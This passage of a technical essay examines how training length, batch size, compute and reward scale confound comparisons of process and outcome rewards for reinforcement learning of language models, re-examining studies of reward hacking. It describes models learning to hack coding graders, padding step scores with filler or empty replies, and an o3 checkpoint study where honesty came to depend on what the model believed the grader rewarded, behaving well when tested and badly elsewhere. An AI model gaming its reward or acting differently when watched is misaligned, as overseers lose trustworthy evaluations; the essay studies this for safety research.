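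The Countdown task produced more varied curves. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. Hacking then emerged within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. It peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero throughout in Llama 3.1 8B, so no single number of updates marks the onset of hacking, even within one environment.

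Their experiment that varied the share of cheating examples, with dataset size and training budget fixed, is more useful for interpreting a comparison. Models given 5% cheating examples began to hack later than those given 10% or 20%. In Llama 3.2 3B, all three versions eventually reached a hack rate of around 80%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, while the others reached roughly 45–52%. A comparison made partway through training would have shown a clear benefit from cleaner data in both models, but in Llama the benefit was temporary.

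Training length can also change what a model's behavior depends on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. To test whether the model was pursuing the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

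| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. More training made the model's honesty depend on what it thought the grader wanted, rather than making it less honest in both cases, since the rate fell under the second belief. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, by varying amounts, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. A long-trained model that believes its steps are being reviewed could therefore behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

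The result may not hold for every model or training recipe. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

### Gradual and sudden onset

Researchers noticed abrupt changes of this kind before language models were trained at scale with reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in a video game and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. They varied network size, training length and other factors. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In one traffic simulation, larger networks kept cars waiting on a ramp so that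 the highway stayed fast, which raised average speed but lengthened commutes.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts from theory that training moves in stages, from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. In a small grid world, performance improved in sudden jumps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose with each one.

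However, the hack rate can rise suddenly even when the model changes gradually. Under exact updates, the log-odds of hacking increase linearly, but the rate goes from 10% to 90% between updates 140 and 228. Plotting log-odds instead of rates would show the hack emerging earlier, but measuring low rates takes many samples. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300 responses contains no hacks about 74% of the time.

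Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. In an interview reported by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, describes single tasks on which the pass rate jumps from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. If each task has its own loophole, a pooled hack rate could hide a series of jumps in the same way.

A small mismatch in training length causes only a small error in a comparison if misbehavior grows gradually, but it can account for the whole result if misbehavior appears suddenly. On the idealized curve, a run stopped at update 150 hacks in 15% of attempts, while an identical run stopped at update 200 hacks in 69%. In the LeetCode environment, where onset varied from about update 80 to update 100, a comparison at update 90 could include one run that had started hacking and another that had not. Sudden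 onset also makes repeated runs important. When the researchers penalized hacks in that environment using a detector with 90% accuracy, the average hack rate was 15%, but only one of the three runs had crossed their threshold for hacking.

Comparing models at a single checkpoint also cannot show whether a reward prevents hacking or only delays it. Suppose a judge that scores individual steps catches some hacks, which cuts a hack's average advantage over an honest response from 1 to 0.25. In the idealized example, the hack spreads a quarter as fast. At update 300, the process-trained model hacks in 0.4% of attempts and the outcome-trained model in 99.7%. By update 1,000, the process-trained model hacks in 96% of attempts. If the judge instead makes hacks earn less reward than honest responses, further training reduces hacking.

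The ranking of rewards by accuracy can depend on when training stops. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three outcome rewards for models that answer questions by searching. One gave credit only for an exact match, another for partial overlap with the correct answer, and the third for partial overlap plus correct formatting. The three sets of runs lasted 180, 230 and 310 updates. Overlap plus formatting led in the two shorter sets. In the longest, overlap alone reached the highest accuracy, 35%, at the last update, and the exact-match reward began to improve accuracy only late in training. In the middle set, accuracy under overlap alone collapsed between updates 130 and 190. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) argues more generally that an algorithm's ranking with a given amount of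 data need not match its ranking in the long run, and that relying on the first ranking has led to wrong conclusions.

When hacking begins depends on how onset is defined. In the LeetCode runs, onset is when hacks outnumber correct solutions. *SimHack* (2026) uses the first update at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. A run with 20% correct responses and 30% hacks has passed the first threshold but not the second.

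*SimHack* tries to predict this date before a run starts. In its coding experiments, a higher initial hack rate did not always lead to earlier onset, so the method also accounts for the rest of the training recipe. It uses a few reference runs to estimate how sampled successes and failures strengthen or weaken each kind of behavior, then simulates the new recipe to produce a distribution of possible onset dates.

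### Why update counts do not compare across runs

The size of an update varies between training runs. The LeetCode researchers used a learning rate of 0.00007, 70 times the rate in *DeepSeekMath*. Their updates were not necessarily 70 times as large, because they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and usually calls for a higher learning rate.

Batch size determines how many responses inform each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient and is more likely to include a rare hack. The LeetCode runs drew 256 responses per update. At a starting rate of 0.09%, that gives one hack or attempted hack about every four updates, compared with about every 35 updates if each used 32 responses. Papers also differ in whether "batch size" counts prompts or responses, so a batch of 256 could mean 256 responses or, with 16 responses per prompt, 4,096.

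The number of responses per prompt also matters. Sixteen prompts with 16 responses each and four prompts with 64 each both produce 256 responses. The larger groups give a lone success about twice the advantage, but they cover a quarter as many problems and so a smaller variety of loopholes.

Some algorithms make several updates from the same responses. If an experimenter samples 1,024 responses, splits them into four parts and goes through them twice, the weights change eight times, although a training log may record a single "step". Reusing responses gets more learning from each sample, but the later updates use responses from an older version of the policy. Experimenters can also reuse prompts while sampling new responses. Khalifa and colleagues went through their Countdown problems five times this way, which gave the model repeated chances to find and reinforce a loophole in any one problem.

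Models can also differ in how much training they had before update zero. If a model has already had *t*₀ updates of size η₀ on a similar reward, the exponent in the idealized formula already includes η₀*t*₀ when the new run begins. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) treats such earlier training as a confound. It uses models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained models on rewards from automatic checks, and compares countermeasures to reward hacking over the same 200 updates with the same optimizer settings.

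Such matching works well when the compared conditions share a reward and a sampling procedure, but less well for two reward types, because their rewards may have different scales.

### Compute as a separate quantity

Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses. It seems a natural common unit for runs with different batch sizes and models, but much of it may go to work that doesn't change the policy. By a common approximation, a model performs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and six to train on one. If a run trains once on each response, its total is roughly

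$$C \approx T\,B\,L\,\left(8N + 2kN_{\text{judge}}\right)$$

where *T* is the number of updates, *B* the number of responses per update and *L* the average number of tokens in a response. *N* and *N*_judge are the numbers of parameters in the policy and the judge, and *k* is how many times the judge reads each token on average.

Suppose the policy has 4 billion parameters, the judge has 32 billion, and every response has ten equally long steps. A judge that scores all the steps in one pass has *k* = 1. A judge that rereads the response from the beginning for each new step has *k* = 5.5. The table shows how many updates the same compute budget allows, ignoring the compute used to run the tests.

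| Source of the reward | Operations per response token | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 32 billion | 1,200 |
| Judge, one pass | 96 billion | 400 |
| Judge, rereading for each step | 384 billion | 100 |

Two runs with equal compute can thus differ twelvefold in the number of updates. Storing the judge's intermediate calculations avoids most of the rereading, but a judge that writes out its reasoning uses more compute. A KL penalty also uses compute, because the reference policy has to read every response. If the reference policy is the same size as the policy being trained, the penalty adds about 25% to the compute used by the run with tests.

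Runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute if their response lengths differ, even when the rewards take equal compute to calculate. In the longest runs of the search-agent experiments, the agent wrote shorter responses and made fewer searches under the two rewards for partial overlap, but searches and total length stayed high under the exact-match reward, so the same number of updates took more compute. A larger model also gets fewer updates from the same compute, though each update may improve it more.

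Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with compute in experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{A - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

Here *P*₀ is the initial pass rate, *A* the ceiling the curve approaches, *C*_mid the midpoint, meaning the compute at which the run has made half its gain, and *b* the steepness. Some choices in a training recipe changed the ceiling, while many others mainly changed how quickly the run approached it. A recipe that looks better with little compute can therefore be worse with a lot. For example, suppose two recipes start at 20% with *b* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of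 5,000. The first leads 40% to 30% at 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 60% to 56% at 10,000.

With *b* = 1, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute. In the idealized example, a hack goes from 10% to 90% of attempts while the number of updates grows by a factor of only about 1.6. A curve of average performance could look smooth while hacking takes over. Khatri and colleagues fitted only performance, and a hack rate may not follow the same form.

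Academic experiments also use far less compute than industrial ones. A LeetCode run took about three hours on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs of a newer type, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. That run generated over 100 million responses, roughly 2,000 times as many as the LeetCode run, and the model's capabilities were still improving with more compute. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses would appear about 100 times in 100 million, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

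### How traits spread, and why varied training matters

The idealized updates also predict what happens to behavior that the reward does not mention. Call any property that a response either has or lacks a trait, and let *q* be the share of responses that have it. For small updates, the change in *q* at each one is approximately

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, r) = \eta\,q(1-q)\left(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\right)$$

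where *s* is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, and the last bracket is the difference in their average rewards. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. Suppose a model writes detailed comments in 10% of its programs. Those programs pass 60% of the time and the others 50%, but only because the model comments more when it has thought the problem through. With η = 0.05 and a constant gap, comments would appear in 23% of programs after 200 updates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a policy trained by GRPO to choose from a small table of actions. Traits correlated with quality became more common and those correlated with poor quality became less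 common, although none of these traits was part of the reward. A longer run can therefore change more incidental traits, including ones that a monitor or an evaluation wrongly counts as signs of safety.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that make each trait more or less common. Researchers could then test explanations of misaligned behavior that they have so far mostly argued about in words. Training variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking, the pursuit of the grader's approval, more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start.

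To see why, suppose that in the idealized example every environment has its own hack, with a starting probability of one in 1,000. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has a starting probability of one in a million but works in every environment. Both earn 1 more unit of reward than an honest response, and each environment gets an equal share of the updates. Every update reinforces the general strategy, while each specific hack is reinforced only by updates in its own environment.

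| Environments | Total updates | Specific hack | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 95.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 400 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.03% | 99.8% |

After 200 updates, varied training almost eliminates misbehavior, but after 400 it replaces narrow hacks with a strategy that would carry over to new tasks. The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis about variety but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints of one run, not runs with more and less varied training.

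An outcome-trained model may receive more varied training than a process-trained one, even if both runs use the same number of updates and the same compute. Developers can easily apply automatic tests to thousands of environments, whereas a judge that scores steps has to be reliable on each kind of task.

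## How differences in optimization pass for effects of the reward type

Replacing an outcome reward with a process reward rarely changes only the reward type. It can also change the size of the reward, the speed of learning, the length of responses and the number of updates that a budget allows. Each of these affects optimization strength, so it can produce a gap in misbehavior rates that looks like an effect of the reward type. The table lists the main ways this happens, including three that earlier sections explained.

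| Difference between the runs | Usual effect on the process-trained model |
|---|---|
| Step scores add up to a larger total | Stronger optimization at the same λ |
| Step scores separate responses that all pass or all fail | Faster learning per update |
| Responses contain more steps | Greater KL distance per response |
| The step judge is weak or noisy | Slower learning per update |
| Only the judged reward comes with a KL penalty | Weaker optimization |
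| The judge uses part of a fixed compute budget | Fewer updates |
| Tests cover more environments than the judge can | Less varied training |

### Step rewards that add up

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a hack relative to an honest response by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the extra reward the hack earns. Suppose a judge fails to recognize a hack and scores each of its ten steps 0.1 higher than the steps of an honest solution, perhaps because the hack's steps are simpler. Averaging the scores gives Δ = 0.1, and adding them gives Δ = 1. With λ = 0.1 and a starting hack rate of 0.01%, the optimal policy under this same judge hacks in 0.03% of attempts if the scores are averaged and in 69% if they are added.

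Adding up step scores also encourages padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the scaling laws, observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus a process reward model's score for every step. The model learned to write many filler steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the filler scored between 0.12 and 0.20 per step, and the whole response scored 146.42. The reward for a correct answer was 5 in their training runs, so about 33 filler steps at 0.15 each added as much reward as solving the problem.

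Adding step scores sharply reduced accuracy on a standard mathematics test. The model started at 24.9% and reached 30.6% when rewarded only for correct answers, but with step scores added it was at 11.2% after one pass through the training questions. Normalizing the step scores only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five, so an experiment that stopped after two passes would have shown almost no harm from the step scores.

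Normalization doesn't put the two reward types on the same scale, because it fixes the scale of each step's score but not of their total. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. If each of ten steps scores half a standard deviation above average, the first step's tokens have an advantage of 5. With an outcome reward that half the group earns, every token in a passing response has an advantage of 1.

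Reward scale matters less in runs without a KL penalty. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the updates nearly unchanged. Gao and colleagues noted this about their scaling-law runs, almost all of which set the KL coefficient λ to 0. With a penalty, the ratio of reward to λ still matters, because Adam's rescaling doesn't change it.

A more reliable remedy is to bound the total. One method that Gao, Xu and colleagues tested subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps earn nothing. Another replaces each score with its difference from the next one and drops the last step's score, which makes the intermediate scores cancel:

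$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

The two methods together brought accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above training on correct answers alone. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* penalizes circular reasoning more directly, subtracting 0.3 when the judge reports it in a response that misses the exact answer. Averaging the scores also bounds the total, but it can still reward padding. If five steps average 0.6, adding five trivial steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.8.

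### Faster learning per update

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If each of *G* responses passes with probability *p*, the chance of such a group under a pass/fail reward is

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

With eight responses per group and a pass rate of 2%, outcome rewards tie in 85% of groups, which then provide no signal. At a pass rate of 50%, they tie in fewer than 1%. Detailed step scores seldom tie, so on hard problems a process-trained model may learn from several times as many groups per update, though what it learns may be less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, and process reward models as denser but prone to bias and hacking.

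In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in speed. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems using a reward for correct answers, step scores from a process reward model, or a mixture of the two. They valued each step by the lowest score from that step onward, which is the remedy for padding described earlier. Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as answer-only runs in about 30% as many updates.

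The models trained only on step scores later began to hack the reward, in one case at update 270. Their reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. They learned to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you.", which scored well because the process reward model scored each step without information about whether anything followed it. When Cheng and colleagues added up the scores instead, training collapsed at update 25.

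If the 30% figure held throughout training, 270 updates on step scores would correspond to about 900 updates on answers, but the answer-only runs on these models lasted 500. After equal numbers of updates, the process-trained model would therefore be more heavily optimized than the outcome-trained one. This gap in optimization may not explain the whole difference, since an answer checker does not reward an empty response however long training lasts.

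Outcome rewards can also provide some information about steps. Suppose four of eight responses share an opening step, and three of those four pass, compared with one of the other four. Passing responses have an advantage of 1 and failing ones −1, so the shared step has an average advantage of 0.5. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that shared openings produce step-level rewards in this way and finds that such openings are common in practice. Larger groups probably contain more shared openings, so giving the outcome run more responses per prompt could narrow the gap in learning speed.

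### Longer responses

KL distance adds up over tokens, so if a process reward leads a model to write three times as many tokens, its KL distance triples for the same change per token. If the two models were matched on KL distance, the process-trained model would therefore have changed much less per token than the outcome-trained one.

The same λ may also limit response length in one implementation but not in another. A penalty on the whole response discourages extra steps. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a token-by-token penalty in the loss, such as GRPO's, omits a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. The decision to begin another step is therefore not penalized for the drift within that step, so the model is freer to pad its answer.

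In experiments with DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that response length correlated only weakly with KL distance. Models trained with a weak KL constraint and a length penalty wrote responses about as short as those of strongly constrained models, but had a significantly higher KL distance and win rate.

### A judge too weak to train on

A process reward from a weak judge can look safe because the model learns little from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a model can also learn little from an accurate judge if the reward variance is low. Reward variance is how much the reward differs among the responses the current policy is likely to produce. A judge that scores every likely response between 0.90 and 0.92 has low reward variance, even if it always ranks the responses correctly.

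They prove that the time needed to raise the average of any reward function by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\right)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds for any reward function, including one that equals 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, so low variance limits how fast the hack rate can rise as well as how fast the model can improve at the task. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported its predictions. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so training with the same judge can be fast for one model and slow for another.

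Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges small score differences, but it enlarges noise equally. If the noise has three times the variance of the real differences, the total standard deviation is twice that of the real differences, and normalization halves the influence of the real differences on each update.

Noise can therefore delay hacking without preventing it, and so can a judge that catches only some hacks. If noise halves a hack's advantage in the idealized training run from the previous section, the process-trained model takes 400 updates instead of 200 to reach a hack rate of 69%. It would probably also improve more slowly on honest tasks, so a low hack rate alongside poor task performance is a reason to suspect undertraining.

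### Two curves that support either verdict

Unequal stopping points can reverse a comparison even if experimenters measure the gold reward perfectly. Suppose that gold reward follows the scaling law for reinforcement learning under both reward types. The outcome curve is the earlier example, and the process curve has new invented coefficients:

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(d) = d\,(1 - 0.4 \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{process}}(d) = d\,(0.8 - 0.3 \ln d)$$

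As before, *d* is the square root of the KL distance. The process reward brings slower improvement at first but also a slower decline.

| KL distance (nats) | Gold reward, outcome-trained | Gold reward, process-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 1.78 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.09 |

The curves cross where 1 − 0.4 ln *d* = 0.8 − 0.3 ln *d*, which gives ln *d* = 2, or a KL distance of about 55 nats. When both models are at the same distance, the outcome-trained model is better below that point and the process-trained model is better above it.

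Stopping the two runs at different distances can exaggerate the advantage of either reward. If the process run stops at 9 nats and the outcome run at 100, the process-trained model leads by 0.62, about twice its lead when both stop at 100. If the outcome run stops at 25 nats and the process run at 100, the outcome-trained model leads by 0.69, more than three times its lead when both stop at 25. Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run would favor the outcome reward, 1.79 to 1.59, and would leave out how badly both models deteriorate later.

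Comparing the models after equal numbers of updates does not solve the problem. Suppose *d* grows by 0.01 per update under the outcome reward and by 0.02 under the process reward, because step scores provide more signal. The process-trained model leads 1.41 to 1.26 after 150 updates, but the outcome-trained model overtakes it at about update 250 and leads 1.78 to 1.09 after 500. At equal updates, the process reward therefore looks better early and worse late, which is the reverse of the pattern at equal KL distance.

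Misbehavior rates can also mislead in both directions. A noisy judge can leave a process-trained model undertrained and so make it look safe. Suppose instead that the judge favors the hack as much as the tests do and that step scores double the speed of learning. After 100 updates, the process-trained model hacks in 69% of attempts and the outcome-trained model in 1.5%. Process rewards look dangerous, although the outcome-trained model reaches the same hack rate after 200 updates. Researchers who expect process rewards to be safer may check less carefully for undertraining when the results agree with them, and sceptics may overlook overtraining for the same reason.

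### Confounders and mediators

Whether to equalize a factor depends on its causal role, as *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains with causal diagrams. Adjusting for a confounder, typically a common cause of the treatment and the result, removes bias, but adjusting for a mediator, through which the treatment affects the result, blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

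In a comparison of rewards, the common cause may be the experimenter's habits, such as using a KL penalty only with judged rewards. The penalty is then correlated with the reward type but not caused by it. Experimenters can adjust for such a confounder by giving both runs the same setting or by trying several settings with each reward.

Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 when they trained on step scores alone and twice that rate in their other runs. This difference confounds an estimate of what the reward type does by itself. But if training on step scores were stable only at the lower rate, a developer would have to adopt the two together, and the lower rate would be part of the method under study.

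The KL distance that a run reaches under identical settings is different, because the reward type partly determines it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises researchers as a general rule not to control for variables that the treatment may have changed. Holding such a variable fixed estimates a controlled direct effect, the part of the effect that does not pass through it. If *Y* is the result and *m* is a chosen KL distance, the two quantities are

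$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{process}) - Y(\text{outcome})$$

$$\text{effect at distance } m = Y(\text{process}, m) - Y(\text{outcome}, m)$$

In the two curves, the outcome run is at 25 nats after 500 updates and the process run is at 100, and the total effect of the process reward on gold reward is about −0.7. At equal distance, the effect is about −0.2 at 25 nats and +0.3 at 100 nats. If the comparison holds the distance at 25 nats, the remaining −0.5 comes from the process run's extra drift. If it holds the distance at 100 nats, drift accounts for −1.0. The effect of the reward type at equal optimization changes with the distance, so no single number describes it.

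Matching on a mediator can also introduce bias. Cinelli and colleagues describe a case in which an unmeasured factor affects both the variable researchers control for and the result. In reinforcement learning, that factor could be whether a run discovers a hack early, which may increase both its KL distance and its hack rate. Suppose process runs usually reach 20 nats, while outcome runs get that far only if they discover a hack. An experimenter who selects finished runs at 20 nats will compare ordinary process runs with outcome runs that hacked. Choosing the distance in advance and measuring every run when it first reaches it reduces this problem, but a run that has discovered a hack may still get there sooner.

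### What each comparison is for

In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) recommend choosing an effect that matches the research question before choosing how to estimate it. A developer deciding between two complete recipes mainly needs the total effect. If a process reward reduces hacking by slowing the model's drift, anyone who trains with those settings gets that benefit, and forcing both models to the same KL distance would remove it from the comparison.

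The total effect may not hold under other settings. If a process-trained model learns slowly, its developer will probably train it for longer, until it performs well enough to be useful. A safety benefit that came only from slow learning could then disappear. The developer could also have got a similar benefit by stopping outcome-based training early, without paying for a judge.

The effect at equal optimization is more useful for testing the theory behind process rewards. Ought and Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging steps removes an incentive to corrupt the outcome measure. If they are right, a process-trained model should misbehave less than an outcome-trained one even when both are equally optimized. Such a result would also be a better guide to longer runs than a gap at one small budget, although the crossing curves show that extrapolating from a single distance can be misleading.

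Equal optimization is hard to establish in practice because it has no agreed definition. Two runs can match on KL distance but differ in number of updates or proxy reward. Experimenters do have an advantage over most researchers who study mediation. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a college-preparation program improves readiness partly by increasing students' self-awareness, and nobody can observe the same program without that effect. In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can change λ or stop a run at a chosen KL distance. But a run stopped early and a run with a strong penalty may behave differently at the same distance, so the research question has to include how the runs are matched.

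### An example from data analysis

An experiment in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how reward type can affect optimization even under shared settings. The paper introduces DataPRM, a process reward model for agents that analyze data by writing and running code. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and can run its own code to check an agent's work. It gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0 to a step with an error the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 to a step with an error the agent could correct, such as a wrong file name.

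They then trained a 7B coding model with GRPO, once with an outcome reward alone and once with a reward that was half outcome and half DataPRM's average step score. Averaging the step scores kept the total between 0 and 1, so longer solutions could not accumulate unlimited reward. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, the outcome replaced that score. Because the "process" reward included the outcome, the experiment tests the effect of adding step scores to an outcome reward.

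With outcome rewards alone, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) had fallen to about 0.12 after 200 updates, and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept increasing. The process-trained model scored higher on both benchmarks (78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench). Its chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts rose during training, while the outcome-trained model's did not.

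Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to more thorough exploration under finer-grained rewards. Tied groups may also have contributed, since the study used only four responses per question. At a pass rate of 80%, all four responses would pass or all four would fail in about 41% of groups, and a model with less varied responses would produce even more ties. The step scores could still distinguish between responses in a tied group.

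After update 200, the process run was still gaining reward while the outcome run had stalled, so equal numbers of updates no longer meant equal progress. This suggests that the process run was optimized more strongly. But the outcome-trained model could have drifted further from the reference policy while gaining less reward, because losing entropy increases KL distance unless the model also concentrates on responses that were already likely under the reference policy. The reward type itself probably caused much of the difference between the runs, so comparing them at matched reward or KL distance would no longer measure the total effect of adding step scores.

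Qiu and colleagues measured capability, not misbehavior, so their results do not show which model would hack more. The process-trained model might have hacked more because optimization continued for longer, or less because DataPRM checked its steps. Comparing hack rates only at the last update could not separate these two effects.

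## Mathematics and agent experiments on process and outcome rewards, re-examined

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their misbehavior rate was the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contained at least one wrong step. For example, one solution correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days but stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

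The paper's main result is that the best model trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4% of the solutions whose final answers were correct, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The two models also had different starting points, and the gap disappears when the starting point is the same.

### Training by expert iteration

Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration instead of PPO or GRPO. In each round, the model writes many attempts, a rule selects good ones, and the model then learns to imitate the selection. They tried three rules:

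- **Final answers.** The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, and training uses solutions with the correct answer.
- **Outcome reward model.** The model writes 96 solutions, and training uses the one that scores highest on a reward model trained to predict final correctness.
- **Process reward model.** The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model trained on human step labels, and continues from there.

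Some runs started from a base model prompted with five worked examples, and others from a model fine-tuned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. For testing, every model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Choosing with a reward model is called reranking.

### The headline at equal starting points

The table gives the results with reranking. The lower figure in each bracketed range counts a reasoning error only if both human raters marked one, and the upper figure counts it if either did.

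| Starting model | Selection in training | Reranking | Reasoning errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answers | Outcome model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompted | Outcome model | Outcome model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | None | Outcome model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned | None | Process model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answers | Outcome model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
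| Fine-tuned | Outcome model | Outcome model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Process model | Process model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The headline result compares the top row with the bottom row, which differ in starting model, training reward and reranker. With final-answer training and outcome reranking held fixed, changing the starting model lowers the error rate from 12.4% to 3.7%, a drop slightly larger than the headline gap. When training started from the fine-tuned model, process rewards did no better than final-answer rewards. The paper states that every model trained directly on final answers had a high rate of reasoning errors, 12.4% at best, but its own results include one at 3.7%.

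The study is too small to rank the fine-tuned models. Raters checked 200 correct solutions per model, so a rate near 4% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points even if the raters are always right. The raters often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even the two headline models have overlapping ranges.

One objection to this re-reading is that Uesato and colleagues count fine-tuning on human solutions as process supervision, because it teaches the model each step and not just the answer. By that definition, the model with 3.7% had process supervision before its outcome-based training began. The data also fit their broader claim that low reasoning error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. But most of this evidence concerns learning from demonstrations, so it does not show that scoring steps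 during reinforcement learning produces sounder reasoning than scoring answers.

The training reward did seem to matter for the prompted model, where using the outcome reward model instead of final answers as the reward cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. That reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the reward model could recognize correct steps more easily than it could work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

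The two reward models were also closely related, because the process model started as a copy of the outcome model and was then trained further on 1,560 labeled solutions at a twentieth of the learning rate. Similar results from the two are therefore unsurprising.

Reranking accounts for much of the low reasoning error. Without reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model made reasoning errors in 11.4% of solutions with correct final answers under majority voting and 4.4% under outcome reranking. The paper gives no reasoning-error rates without reranking for the models trained against reward models, so the effect of those rewards on the policy itself is unclear.

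Training length may also have differed. Each run lasted five rounds, but Uesato and colleagues kept each model from the round with its lowest final-answer error on the test problems, which may not have been the same round for every model.

### How strongly each rule selected

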